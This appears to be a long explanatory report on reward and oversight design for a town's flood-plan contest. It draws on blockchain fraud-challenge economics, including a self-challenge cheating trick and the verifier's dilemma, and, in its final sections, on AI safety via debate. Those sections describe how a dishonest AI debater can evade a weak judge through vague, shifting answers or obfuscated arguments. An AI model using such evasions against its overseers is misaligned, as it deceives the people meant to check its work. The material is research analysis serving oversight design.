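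The town could ask for larger bonds from firms that have more to gain. A $10,000 bond for the second firm and a $1,000 bond for the tenth would make honest critiques worthwhile and spurious ones unprofitable for both firms. With the weak judge, the second firm's bond would have to exceed $38,000, which some firms couldn't afford. Hiding the ranking would reduce the temptation to file spurious critiques, but also the incentive to look hard at the leading plan.

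All of this applies to decisive flaws. A rival who reports a flaw the entrant can repair gets the reward but does not benefit from the entrant's removal.

### Paying several rivals for the same flaw

When several firms report the same flaw and the clerk merges their critiques, the town still has to decide whom to pay. The table assumes a $2,000 reward and 39 rivals who each have a 10% chance of finding the flaw, so 3.9 of them find it on average. The last column shows what a firm that has found the flaw can expect to receive, before allowing for mistakes by the judge.

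| Rule | Payment if four rivals find the flaw | Cost to the town if four find it | Average reward for a finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| First finder takes all | $2,000 to one, nothing to the others | $2,000 | $504 |
| Equal split | $500 each | $2,000 | $504 |
| Every finder gets the full reward | $2,000 each | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| Reward halves with each extra finder | $250 each | $1,000 | $285 |

The first two rules pay the same on average if every finder is equally likely to be first. In practice, paying only the first finder favours quick firms and encourages everyone to file before they have collected good evidence. A firm that expects to be slow may not look for flaws at all.

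An equal split removes the race, but it rewards people who file under several names. If two rivals find a flaw, each gets $1,000. If one of them gets two friends to submit the same critique, that group collects $1,500 and the other rival gets $500. Paying everyone in full makes this worse, because each extra name brings in another $2,000 and nobody loses money by sharing the critique.

The last rule comes from TrueBit, a system that pays people to check calculations done by others. Under the rule in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019), k successful challengers each receive J/2^(k − 1), where J is the full reward. If the full reward is $2,000, a lone challenger gains nothing by also challenging under a second name, since the two payments would be $1,000 each. Under three names, the payments would be $500 each, for a total of $1,500.

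The rule has two drawbacks. Someone who wants to drive away honest checkers can file a hundred challenges against one error and reduce everyone's reward to almost nothing. Koch and Reitwießner (2018) point out in *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* that even without an attack, it is very hard to predict whether taking part will pay.

The town knows which firms have entered, so it has less need for such a harsh rule. It can split the reward equally and count each firm once, as Code4rena does, and keep critiques sealed until the deadline so nobody can copy them.

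*Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) studies which payment rule makes it most likely that somebody finds a flaw. In the model, each searcher knows their own cost of searching and searches only if it is below a threshold. When the total prize money is fixed, offering all of it as one prize encourages the most searching. Dividing it in advance into equal shares, one for each possible finder, encourages the least, because the shares set aside for people who find nothing are never paid.

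A single prize costs the town no less on average than paying every finder. In the table's example, the town could pay each finder $504 instead of giving $2,000 to one of them, and a firm that finds the flaw would expect the same reward. The town's bill would then vary with the number of finders.

Gersbach and colleagues also show that inviting more searchers can lower the chance of finding a flaw, because each newcomer reduces what the others can expect to earn, and some of them stop looking. Adding a hired expert can have the same effect if the expert isn't good enough. Even an unlimited crowd may miss the flaw unless some people can search at no cost or enjoy searching. The town's contest probably has a few searchers whose costs are close to zero, such as firms that have already rejected the same pumps.

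### How a cheater can collect the reward

When critics defeat a firm's plan, the town might pay them from that firm's bond. Many blockchain systems use a similar scheme, which a cheater can exploit.

A blockchain is a shared record kept by many computers, which all repeat the same calculations. An optimistic rollup saves money by doing the calculations elsewhere. An operator, the *proposer*, posts the result with a deposit, and the result stands if nobody challenges it in time. A challenger who proves the result wrong receives part of the deposit.

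*Hollow Victory*, an earlier paper by Suhyeon Lee, describes the trick. The proposer posts a false result. If an honest challenger objects, the proposer also files a challenge from a second account and deliberately loses to that account first, so the reward goes back to the proposer. If the deposit is D and the winner receives a fraction α of it, the proposer loses only (1 − α)D. With a $50,000 deposit and a 90% reward, a failed fraud costs $5,000 instead of $50,000, and the honest challenger receives no reward for its work.

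Paying the winner a smaller fraction of the confiscated deposit makes the trick less useful, but it also gives honest people less reason to check. According to the paper, Arbitrum, a leading rollup, guarantees the winner only 1%, although its governing organisation can award more.

The cheater may not need an accomplice. *Hollow Victory* also describes an auction in which the proposer sells the right to win the first dispute. Suppose nine challengers each value the reward at between $990 and $1,000. The highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, which averages $998, and keeps a surplus of about $1. Most of the reward therefore goes back to the cheater. The other eight have paid the cost of taking part and receive nothing.

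In *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, Lee, Nguyen and Lee (December 2025) asked whether any choice of deposit and reward could prevent this. Their model has N potential challengers, of whom a fraction φ, less than half, secretly work with the proposer. The proposer deposits D. If someone proves fraud, the winners share αD and the system destroys the rest. Each challenger pays an initial cost to find the fraud and a processing cost to complete the dispute.

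The scheme has to meet two goals. Every honest challenger must at least break even on average, even in the worst case. The proposer and confederates together must lose at least a fraction η of the deposit whenever somebody catches them.

#### One winner

The first three results cover systems that reward a single challenger. They differ in who decides which challenge comes first.

If the proposer sells the first place, the proposer's confederate can always outbid honest challengers, because the payment stays within their group. Every honest challenger then loses the initial cost, whatever the deposit or reward.

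If an outsider sells the first place, as the operators who arrange blockchain transactions often do, the proposer doesn't get the money back. But the challengers have already paid to find the fraud, so each will bid up to the reward minus the remaining processing cost. Competition pushes the price close to that level, leaving the winner almost nothing to cover the cost of finding the fraud. This depends on strong competition, because a challenger with much lower processing costs than the others could keep the difference.

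If the system picks at random among challenges that arrive at about the same time, each challenger wins with probability 1/N. They break even only if

αD ≥ N × (initial cost) + (processing cost).

With an initial cost of $400 and a processing cost of $100, ten challengers need a reward of $4,100, and 40 need $16,100. If the deposit is fixed, the scheme fails when there are too many challengers.

#### Many winners

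Lee and colleagues then let every valid challenge share the reward equally. The order no longer matters, so a confederate can't shut honest challengers out and nobody has a reason to pay for first place. If c is the highest total cost that any challenger faces, both goals hold when

Nc/D ≤ α ≤ the smaller of 1 and (1 − η)/φ.

The lower limit ensures that the reward covers the challengers' costs. The upper limit is needed because the confederates take a fraction φ of the reward, which reduces the cheating group's loss to (1 − φα)D.

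Suppose a sponsor holds a $50,000 deposit and there are 40 challengers, each with costs of up to $500. Sixteen of them are confederates, so φ is 0.4. If the sponsor wants cheaters to lose at least 70% of the deposit, the reward fraction can be anywhere from 40% to 75%. At 60%, each challenger receives $750 and makes a profit of at least $250. The confederates recover $12,000, so the cheating group loses $38,000, or 76% of the deposit.

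The paper presents rewarding everyone as a way around the scaling problem, but the lower limit still rises with N. In this example, rewarding everyone takes at least $20,000, compared with $16,100 for one randomly chosen winner. The single-winner rule is cheaper because only the winner pays the processing cost, but rewarding everyone works even when somebody can manipulate the order.

The limit on confederates also matters because if a cheater could open unlimited accounts, the group's share of the reward would approach 100%, and only the destroyed part of the deposit would deter cheating. TrueBit handles this by paying challengers at most half of a cheater's deposit. In a 2026 talk, *Economic Security in Optimistic-Style Challenges*, Lee again considered combining shared rewards with partial destruction of the deposit.

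#### What carries over to the town

A firm with a bad flood plan has more to lose than a proposer, because no confederate can win back its chance at the prize. But that chance may be worth little if the plan is bad. If the town pays the firm's whole bond to the first critic, the firm can enter a plan it knows is flawed and hope nobody notices. If someone does, a friendly competitor can file the same critique first and return the money, so the firm risks almost nothing and the honest rival goes unpaid.

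The firm also has more time to prepare than anyone else, because it knows about the flaw before it submits the plan. Its friend can have a complete critique ready on the first morning. Lee and colleagues raise the same concern about newer rollups that settle a dispute with a single proof, because a cheating proposer can start computing that proof before it publishes the false result.

*Hollow Victory* suggests two remedies that would suit the town. The first is to hold all rewards until every dispute about a plan is over. The second is to have challengers commit to their decisions in secret and reveal them together, which for the town means sealing critiques until the deadline. The town should also keep part of each losing entrant's bond, and could put the money towards the judge's fees instead of destroying it.

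The town needs only one good critique of each decisive flaw, so it can relax the model's requirement that honest critics not lose money. Lee and colleagues consider this weaker goal and warn that safety would then depend on who takes part and what it costs them. That risk is serious in a system open to anonymous strangers, but smaller for the town, which has the names of all 39 rivals and can ask a few of them what they would charge to read a plan.

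## What silence from rivals tells the judge

Some of the 40 flood plans will have drawn no critique by the deadline. The town's rules keep these plans eligible, and one of them will usually win. How far the town can trust this *silence* from rivals depends on how hard they looked for flaws and what they could prove.

### From silence to a probability

In the earlier example, half of all plans have a decisive flaw, rivals expose 80% of those flaws and wrongly attack 20% of the sound plans, and the judge is always right. Out of 100 plans, that gives:

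| What happens to the plan | Flawed | Sound | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attacks it | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Rivals attack it and the judge clears it | 0 | 10 | 0% |
| Rivals attack it and the judge removes it | 40 | 0 | 100% |
| It survives, attacked or not | 10 | 50 | 17% |

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same 20% for a silent plan. Before anyone reads the plan, the odds that it is flawed are 1 to 1. Rivals stay silent on 20% of flawed plans and 80% of sound ones, so silence multiplies the odds by 20/80, making them 1 to 4, or a 20% chance. In general, if rivals attack a share d of flawed plans and a share s of sound ones, silence multiplies the odds by (1 − d)/(1 − s).

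Silence from rivals is therefore reassuring only when they attack flawed plans more often than sound ones. How reassuring it is also depends on the share of plans that are flawed. If that share is 80%, which may be closer to the truth near the top of the ranking, a plan that nobody attacks is flawed half the time.

In the table, a plan that the judge clears after a rival attacks it looks even safer than a plan no rival attacked, but that depends on two generous assumptions. One is that rivals who miss a plan's real flaw never object to something else in it. If they raise such objections as often as they attack sound plans, a cleared plan has the same 17% chance of being flawed as a plan no rival attacked. The other is that the judge makes no mistakes. If she gets 10% of her rulings wrong, 4 of the 13 plans she clears are flawed, or 31%.

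The town can't work out these rates from the record of the contest. Suppose that, out of 100 plans, the judge upholds critiques of 40 and rejects critiques of 10, and nobody attacks the other 50. The example gives these results, but so does a contest in which 80% of plans are flawed and rivals attack half of all plans at random. Of the plans nobody attacked, 20% are flawed in the example and 80% are flawed in the other contest.

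### How many rivals looked, and how differently

If five rivals each have a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw, and their chances are independent, at least one of them finds it about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). But if they all use the same software and checklist, they either all find it or all miss it, and their joint chance is still 30%. If half of plans are flawed and a fifth of sound plans are wrongly attacked, a plan that no rival attacks is then flawed 47% of the time, compared with 17% when the rivals are independent.

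Real firms probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose every firm looks for the same half of all flaws and finds 60% of those, while nobody looks for the other half. Each firm still finds 30% of flaws overall, but five together find only 49%, and adding more firms can't raise that above 50%. The town would gain more from one critic with a different background than from ten more of the same kind.

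Some rivals won't read the plan. Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske allow for this in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) by multiplying each person's chance of finding a flaw by the chance that they search. If each of the five rivals has only a 50% chance of reading plan 17, the chance that at least one of them finds its flaw falls from 83% to 56%. When a firm stays silent, the town can't tell whether it read the plan carefully and found nothing or never opened it.

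### Why competition should bring out the truth

Economists have shown that, under some conditions, a judge with little expertise can learn the whole truth from people who each want to influence her decision.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied parties who can withhold facts but can't fake them, because the decision-maker can verify what they provide. A shrewd and well-informed judge may not need competition. If she knows that every firm can get a test certificate for its pumps, and one firm doesn't show her one, she can assume that its pumps failed the test. A judge who lacks that knowledge can rely on competition instead, provided that the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe this condition more simply as requiring that someone wants the judge to know the truth, whatever it is.

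In a contest between two firms, the condition holds because plan 17's own firm wants the judge to know if the plan is sound, and the other firm wants the judge to know if it is flawed. With 40 firms, the condition still holds for a flaw that only plan 17 has, although without a reward each rival would gain only about $64 from exposing it. It fails for a flaw that all 40 plans share, such as an outdated rainfall rule, because a firm that noticed the flaw and pointed it out would also reveal it in its own plan.

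Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, showed that the parties need to be able to prove surprisingly little, as long as the judge knows that they want different decisions. Someone will then have a reason to correct any mistaken conclusion she draws. Glazer and Rubinstein (2000), in *Debates and Decisions*, summarise the result by saying that the judge can believe a party's claim unless someone refutes it. The town treats unchallenged claims in much the same way.

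This rule requires rivals to be able to show that false claims are false. A single data sheet, for example, can show that a pump won't lift water eight metres. Firms don't have to prove that their claims are true, and no firm could prove that its pumps will work in every storm for 30 years. The rule works badly for flaws that are hard to prove. A rival may be convinced that residents will block the embankment in court but is unlikely to risk its bond on that prediction, so the judge can infer very little from its silence about the embankment.

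In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, a judge has time to hear only part of the case. Each of five facts favours one of two debaters, and the judge should rule for the debater favoured by at least three. Both debaters know all five facts and want to win. There are 32 possible combinations of facts, and the table shows the fewest that lead to a wrong decision under each procedure, counting a coin-flip decision as half a mistake.

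| Procedure | Wrong decisions out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One debater presents two favourable facts | 4 |
| Both debaters present one favourable fact at the same time | 5 |
| One debater presents a favourable fact and the other replies with one | 3 |
| One debater names three facts as favourable and the other wins by disproving one | 0 |

Replies help because the judge can learn from what the second debater leaves out. Under the best reply rule Glazer and Rubinstein found, if the first debater opens with fact 1, the second can win only by replying with fact 2. If the second debater replies with fact 4 instead, the judge can infer that fact 2 favours the first debater.

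People seem to expect this kind of inference. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals. An opponent had just shown that it had got worse in Bangkok, and the students could reply with evidence of improvement in Manila, Cairo, Brussels or Mexico City. Half chose Manila, even though its closeness to Bangkok is irrelevant to the argument. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that listeners would take any other reply as an admission that Manila had got worse too. Similarly, if a rival spent two weeks on plan 17 and objected only to its handrails, the town's engineer could infer that the rival probably found nothing wrong with the pumps.

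The procedure with no mistakes is most like the town's contest. If at least three facts favour the first debater, that debater can name three that nobody can disprove. If fewer do, any three the debater names will include a false claim. The judge never has to check more than one fact, and if the rival disputes none of them, the first debater has proved the whole case.

That result depends on the opponent knowing everything. If the opponent independently misses each false claim 20% of the time, the expected number of wrong decisions rises to 2.2 out of 32. If the opponent misses 70% of false claims, like one of the firms above, the expected number rises to 9.8.

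A laboratory experiment gives some support to checking only part of a message. In *Communication with partially verifiable information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton had one player send another a two-part message. In some versions, the receiver could see evidence on one part, which helped them. The senders had no rivals, though, so the experiment doesn't test what a judge should infer when rivals stay silent.

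All of these models assume the parties already know the facts, but in the town's contest, rivals have to spend time and money to learn whether plan 17 is flawed.

### Why nobody may be looking

If the contest works so well that firms stop submitting flawed plans, rivals have nothing to find and stop reading one another's plans. A firm can then get away with submitting a flawed plan.

This problem is known as the *verifier's dilemma*, and *It Takes Two* states it as a theorem. Suppose a checker can report only success or failure, honest work always passes, and checking costs something. Then no system of payments can produce a Nash equilibrium in which the worker is always honest and the checker always checks. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour, but if the work is always honest, the checker can save the cost of checking by reporting success without looking.

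Much of the research on this problem concerns rollups, the blockchain systems described in the previous section. One honest checker is enough to stop a false result. If nobody challenges it before the deadline, usually seven days, the person who posted it may be able to steal users' deposits.

Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, model a game between a poster and one checker. Checking costs C. If the checker catches a false result, the poster loses a deposit, R, to the checker. If the false result gets through, the poster gains U and the checker loses L.

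| | Poster submits a false result | Poster submits a true result |
|---|---|---|
| Checker checks | Checker gains R − C, poster loses R | Checker loses C, poster gets nothing |
| Checker doesn't check | Checker loses L, poster gains U | Neither gains or loses |

Whatever fixed choices the two make, one of them would do better by switching. The only equilibrium is a *mixed* one, in which both choose at random. The checker is equally happy to check or not when the poster lies with probability C/(R + L). The poster is equally happy to lie or not when the checker checks with probability U/(R + U). A lie gets through when the poster lies and the checker doesn't check, which has probability

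C/(R + L) × R/(R + U).

In Mamageishvili and Felten's example, checking costs $1, the deposit is $1 million, the checker could lose $100,000, and the rollup holds $1 billion. The poster lies in about one of every 1.1 million results and the checker skips one result in a thousand, so a lie gets through in about one of every billion results.

Raising the deposit to $100 million would make lies about 90 times rarer. But the checker would then skip 9% of results, about 90 times as many as before, so lies would get through just as often. If the rate of lies fell below equilibrium, a rational checker would never check, as *opML* (2024) points out for a system that checks the outputs of AI models.

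Adding checkers doesn't help either. With 12, each checks only 44% of the time, because they may have to share the reward. The chance that nobody checks is still about one in a thousand, and lies are about six times as common as with one checker. The earlier calculation for independent rivals assumed that each rival's effort doesn't depend on how many others there are. In this model, effort falls as the number of checkers rises, and silence from 12 checkers is weaker evidence than silence from one.

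Li, in *On the Incentive Compatibility of Optimistic Blockchain Mechanisms*, goes further and concludes that with enough potential checkers, nobody will check and every would-be cheater will cheat. That seems too strong. In Li's model, the people who check share a reward larger than the cost of checking, so if nobody else were checking, any potential checker could profit by starting.

Li's model allows the checker's reward and the cheater's penalty to be different amounts, which suits the town. But Li lets a cheater keep the gain even after being caught, whereas a plan the town removes can't win. The next table therefore combines Li's separate payments with Mamageishvili and Felten's assumption that a cheater gains only if nobody catches the lie. One rival can check each plan for $500, and a check always finds a flaw if there is one. The reward is $2,000, the firm's bond is $1,000, and getting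 a flawed plan past the rival is worth $2,500 to the firm.

| Terms | Plans with a deliberate flaw | Chance that the rival checks | Chance that a silent plan is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 25% | 71% | 9% |
| Reward raised to $4,000 | 12.5% | 71% | 4% |
| Bond raised to $2,000 | 25% | 56% | 13% |

A rival's silence is more reliable when the reward is larger and less reliable when the bond is larger. A larger bond gives firms more to lose, so less checking is enough to deter cheating, and in equilibrium the rival checks less.

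Most flaws in flood plans are probably honest mistakes, though, and firms don't make fewer mistakes because their rivals are paying attention. In that case, the share of flawed plans doesn't depend on whether rivals check. If checking a plan costs $500 and exposing a flaw earns $2,000, checking is profitable for a rival only when more than 25% of plans are flawed. If only 20% are flawed, the rival doesn't check, and a plan it hasn't criticized has a 20% chance of being flawed. This is the same risk as in the first example, where half of the plans were flawed but rivals exposed most of the flaws.

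Rollups have worked better in practice than one might expect from these models. Li attributes this partly to people who check without being paid, and notes that Arbitrum's documentation assumes at least one well-behaved, active checker. Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, adds that frequent users may check to protect their own transactions. Residents of the low-lying district have a similar interest in the flood plans, so the town could accept critiques from them as well as from rival firms.

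### Making sure that someone looks

Mamageishvili and Felten suggest paying people for checking even when they find nothing wrong. To make sure they checked, the system requires them to post a short message after some results but not others. A checker can find out whether a message is due only by combining a secret number with the correct answer to the calculation. Anyone who fails to post a required message loses their stake. If checking costs $1 and posting costs 10 cents, a $20 payment for each required message covers the checker's costs as long as messages are due slightly more than one time in 20. With a suitable stake, it then pays to check every result.

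This works because the calculation has one exact answer, but a flood plan doesn't have one. The town could ask rivals to recalculate plan 17's peak flow from the plan's figures, but a firm could do that without considering whether the figures are realistic. Landis also warns that someone would have to check that people had searched properly, and that the checker would need incentives too.

#### Planted flaws

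The sponsor can also plant flaws and pay people to find them. In Mamageishvili and Felten's model, the checker always checks when the system's designer posts false results more often than C/(R + L). With a checking cost C of $500 and a reward R of $2,000, more than one plan in four would have to be flawed. If all the real plans were sound, the town would have to add 14 fake ones and pay $28,000 in rewards. A single fake plan with a reward of about $21,000 would have the same effect. Either way, the total reward has to cover the cost of reading every plan, and that is enough for only one rival.

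Planted flaws can be better value when real flaws are common, because people looking for one kind may find the other. Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske show that one planted bug is enough to get the full benefit. In one of their examples, a real bug has a 50% chance of existing, and each of two people who can search for it has a 50% chance of finding it if it exists and they search. The prize budget is a quarter of what the bug is worth to the sponsor. Using some of that budget for a planted bug raises each person's chance of searching from 12% to 22%, and the chance that someone finds the real bug, if it exists, from 12% to 21%. With a budget of about half the bug's value, planting one would add nothing.

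In their model, the best planted bug is one that every searcher finds, because anyone who searches at all looks for every bug. Real rivals might look only for the easy ones. If the town planted an addition error in a cost table, firms could collect the reward by skimming the tables, without looking at the pumps. Planted flaws should therefore be about as hard to find as the real ones that worry the town.

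The town also has to prove that it planted the flaws in advance. Gersbach and colleagues suggest a cryptographic commitment. For example, the town could publish a digital fingerprint of its list of flaws, then reveal the list after the contest. Disguising the fake plans may be harder. Landis points out that if only certain participants make deliberate mistakes, checkers may look only at those participants' work. In a contest among firms that know one another, a plan from an unfamiliar company would stand out, so the town might have to hide every firm's name.

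The town can also use planted flaws to estimate what share of real flaws rivals find. This takes no work from the judge, because the clerk already knows which flaws were planted. If rivals find 8 out of 10 planted flaws, the best estimate is 80%, but with so few flaws the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. In a contest where half of the plans are flawed and rivals wrongly attack a fifth of the sound ones, the chance that a plan no rival attacked is flawed could then be anywhere from 3% to 41%. The estimate also assumes that real flaws are no harder to find than planted ones.

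*It Takes Two* covers systems that have no trusted judge. It combines planted flaws with payments that depend on how each checker's report compares with the others'. The town doesn't need those payments, because its engineer can rule on disputed flaws.

#### Audits

The judge could fully assess some plans whether or not anyone attacks them. Landis calculates how often a sponsor has to do this to deter cheating without rivals' help. If a cheater would gain z but lose a stake s if caught, the chance of an audit has to exceed z/(z + s). With a $2,500 gain and a $1,000 bond, that threshold is 71%, so the engineer would have to assess 29 of the 40 plans, which would take 87 days. She has time for two, or 5%, which would deter cheating only if the bond were above $47,500.

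Random audits can also measure how often unchallenged plans are flawed, but two are far too few. Even if 78% of unchallenged plans were flawed, two random audits would both find no flaw about 5% of the time. If a large conference audited 60 unchallenged papers at random and found no serious flaw, it could be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of such papers have a serious flaw that its auditors would catch.

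The town can make better use of its judge by auditing the plan that is about to win. In the original example, that plan has a 17% chance of being flawed. If a full assessment catches every flaw, the first audit confirms the winner five times out of six. Otherwise, the judge audits the next surviving plan. The audits take three and a half days on average and never more than six. Both plans fail in about 3% of contests, or more often if firms tend to make the same mistakes.

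## How debate and cross-examination narrow a dispute

If a rival says that plan 17 will exceed its $8 million budget, settling that objection may take the judge as long as assessing the whole plan. AI safety researchers face a similar problem when someone has to judge the work of a system that knows more than the judge does. One proposed solution is *debate*, in which two AI models argue in front of a human judge until their disagreement is narrow enough for the judge to settle.

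### From a budget to a price

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. Two models see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one model gains, the other loses. Developers would train the models on many such debates, after which a model could answer a question without holding a debate.

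The debate proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A debater needs to expose only one flaw in its opponent's case, so it attacks the weakest point. The opponent must defend that point with further claims, and the debater then attacks the weakest of those. In competitive debating, by contrast, a team loses credit for any argument it leaves unanswered.

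The same method could settle the dispute about plan 17's budget. The firm first divides its $8 million into limits of $2 million for the pump house, $5 million for the embankment and $1 million for the drains. The rival disputes the embankment. The firm then divides that $5 million into $1.2 million for earth, $3 million for steel piling and $0.8 million for labour, and the rival disputes the piling. The firm says it needs 2,000 tonnes of steel at $1,500 a tonne. The rival accepts the tonnage but produces a supplier's quote of $2,600 a tonne.

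The judge now has to check only the price of steel. If the quote is right, the piling alone will cost $5.2 million, which is more than the firm allowed for the whole embankment.

This works because the limits add up to the budget. If the plan costs more than $8 million, at least one part must exceed its limit, however the firm divides the money. If the plan costs less, an honest firm can choose limits that no part exceeds. With 1,024 items in the budget, the firm could keep dividing the disputed part in half, and the judge would have to check ten sums and one item.

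Irving and his coauthors use the same halving to settle how many prime numbers there are below a very large number. They also prove that a judge who can do only short calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. But a perfect debater always knows which half contains the error, while a real rival may know that the budget is too low without knowing which item is wrong.

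### Debaters and contestants

In the original proposal, debaters choose what to argue and may give the same answer, so neither is forced to lie. Experimenters often assign one debater the wrong answer to test whether honesty wins. In some later versions, one model has to challenge whatever the other proposes, so every answer has an opponent. Critics in the town's contest are volunteers, so some plans may not get any.

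Debaters are usually copies of one model, so their abilities are roughly equal. Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Competitors in a contest aren't evenly matched in this way, but there are many more critics, and only one of them needs to know about the flaw. When there are only two debaters, or two entries in a contest, neither side needs a separate reward for exposing the other's mistakes.

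The 2018 paper also describes a version with many agents, in which a new pair argues at each step, so nobody has to defend someone else's earlier mistake. The town could do something similar by letting one rival take over another's critique. However, the judge would have to decide who did better at each step, which can be harder than deciding who won overall. For example, a beginner can score a finished game of Go without knowing which moves were mistakes.

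Irving and his coauthors considered rewarding both debaters when both seemed honest, but decided against it because the two could agree on a consistent set of lies. In a contest, firms gain from exposing one another's flaws but not from exposing flaws they share.

Opposition also has drawbacks. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't know the judge's standard and have to learn it from her verdicts. In some cases, opposed debaters never learn to give correct answers, while cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes. In some problems that cooperating debaters could learn with d mistakes, k wrong verdicts by the judge lead to a number of mistakes at least proportional to d × k. A town that holds one contest gives firms little chance to learn from verdicts, so it should explain its standard in advance.

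*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces opposition between the AI experts with an approach borrowed from mediation. The experts look for the central point of disagreement, acknowledge what is right in each other's arguments, and narrow the dispute step by step.

A debate also compares answers instead of testing one against a fixed standard. In an example from the 2018 paper, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. Bob can always answer with a better destination, so Alice's safest opening is to recommend the best destination she knows. Rivals in the town's contest can't respond to a plan with a better one, because they have to submit their own plans before they see anyone else's.

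A knockout tournament would take 39 debates to find the best of 40 plans, and if all 40 were bad, the winner would still be bad. Critiques can remove plans with decisive flaws, but they can't show which of two sound plans is better, so the town still needs its junior readers' ranking. Refereed learning, covered in the next section, uses two competing advisers to help a weak judge choose between two candidates.

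### Questioning a copy

A dishonest debater can avoid defeat by being vague. Suppose the firm behind plan 17 claims that its pumps cost $40,000 each and will clear the district in six hours. The manufacturer sells a small pump that meets the price and a large one that meets the time. If a rival disputes the price, the firm says it meant the small pump. If the rival disputes the time, it says it meant the large one. The debate follows only one of these disputes, so the judge hears a true answer and never sees that the two claims are incompatible.

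Barnes and Christiano describe this problem in *Debate update* (2020), a report on debates between people, many of them about physics puzzles. Their solution is a form of *cross-examination*. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater, so the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has all the information the debater had then, but can't tell which part of the argument the opponent later attacked.

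A copy of plan 17's firm therefore couldn't choose the convenient pump. The rival would attack the price if the copy named the large pump, and the time if it named the small one. If different copies gave different answers, the rival could show the judge the contradiction. Five copies that each picked a pump at random would all agree one time in 16.

In a small experiment in the 2018 paper, two programs argued about which digit appeared in an image, and a third program judged them after seeing only six pixels. The honest program won 89% of the time when its opponent had to commit to a false digit in advance, but only 74% when its opponent could adapt its answer.

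In theory, cross-examination extends the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may be far too long for the judge to read. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

#### What the town can borrow

The town can stop a firm from changing its answers to suit the attack, even though it can't copy the firm, and doing so takes none of the judge's time. Rivals could send questions to the clerk before they file critiques, and the firm would have to answer every question before it saw any objections. The clerk could also question two of the firm's engineers separately. It would do no harm if the engineers agreed on their answers beforehand, because agreeing on one pump commits the firm to it.

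The town could borrow several other rules:

- **Attacking the conclusion.** A debater can mislead the judge with claims that are all true. Barnes and Christiano let the opponent dispute whether the claims, taken together, support the answer. Rivals should likewise be able to accept every numbered claim in a plan and still argue that the district will flood.
- **Paying to continue.** A dishonest debater can return to the same question again and again. Under Barnes and Christiano's rules, a debater has to give up a small part of its score to choose where the debate goes next. A bond or a filing fee does the same job.
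- **Naming the first error.** In the 2018 paper, a critic of a long proof has to say where the first mistake is. If that step turns out to be sound, the critic can't move on to an earlier one.
- **Scoring probabilities.** Suppose a firm gives its embankment a 99.99% chance of surviving the year, and a rival correctly puts the chance at 98%. If the judge rewards whoever comes closer to what happens, the firm will win 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano use a scoring rule that penalises confident mistakes heavily enough for the rival to do better on average.

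Two copies of a model have much the same knowledge, so each has a good chance of predicting where the other is bluffing. The town can't rely on this with competing firms, because they know different things. A rival may not realise, for example, that the manufacturer sells two pumps.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Barnes and Christiano's main finding was that a dishonest debater can often make an argument that both sides know is wrong, but in which neither can find the mistake. They call this an *obfuscated argument*, and they couldn't solve the problem.

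Suppose plan 17 includes a 10,000-line spreadsheet that puts the maximum water level at 1.9 metres. A rival's engineers are sure from their work in similar districts that this is too low, but every line looks reasonable. If only one line is wrong, checking one line at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. The judge can't just take the rival's word, because a dishonest rival could make the same complaint about a correct spreadsheet, and spot checks would rarely distinguish the two cases.

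Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know is not prime but have not been able to factor. A dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false. But an opponent who could always tell which one was false could keep narrowing the range until they found a factor, which nobody has done.

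They didn't think this trick would fool a judge, because an honest debater could explain that proving a number isn't prime is much easier than factoring it. They worried more about their physics puzzles because, as far as they could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every one they were studying.

A debater can build a argument whose flaws cross-examination won't reveal. It picks a smaller claim that would support its answer, one that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It then supports that claim in the same way, and so on. If the answer is wrong, the argument ends up containing several false claims, but the debater doesn't know which ones they are, so the opponent can't find out by questioning the debater.

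Honest arguments can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two such arguments, and each part had about 30 steps. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on a single step. If an argument needs 60 steps, the judge is 99% sure of each, and their errors are independent, she can be only about 55% sure of the conclusion.

They conclude that a judge can trust a large argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would make its conclusion wrong.

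One advantage of the town's contest is that a rival can attack the spreadsheet's conclusion without finding the faulty line. If a gauge recorded 2.3 metres in a smaller storm under the same conditions, the judge can reject the spreadsheet's result at once. The problem remains when the rival's only evidence is experience it can't explain to the judge.

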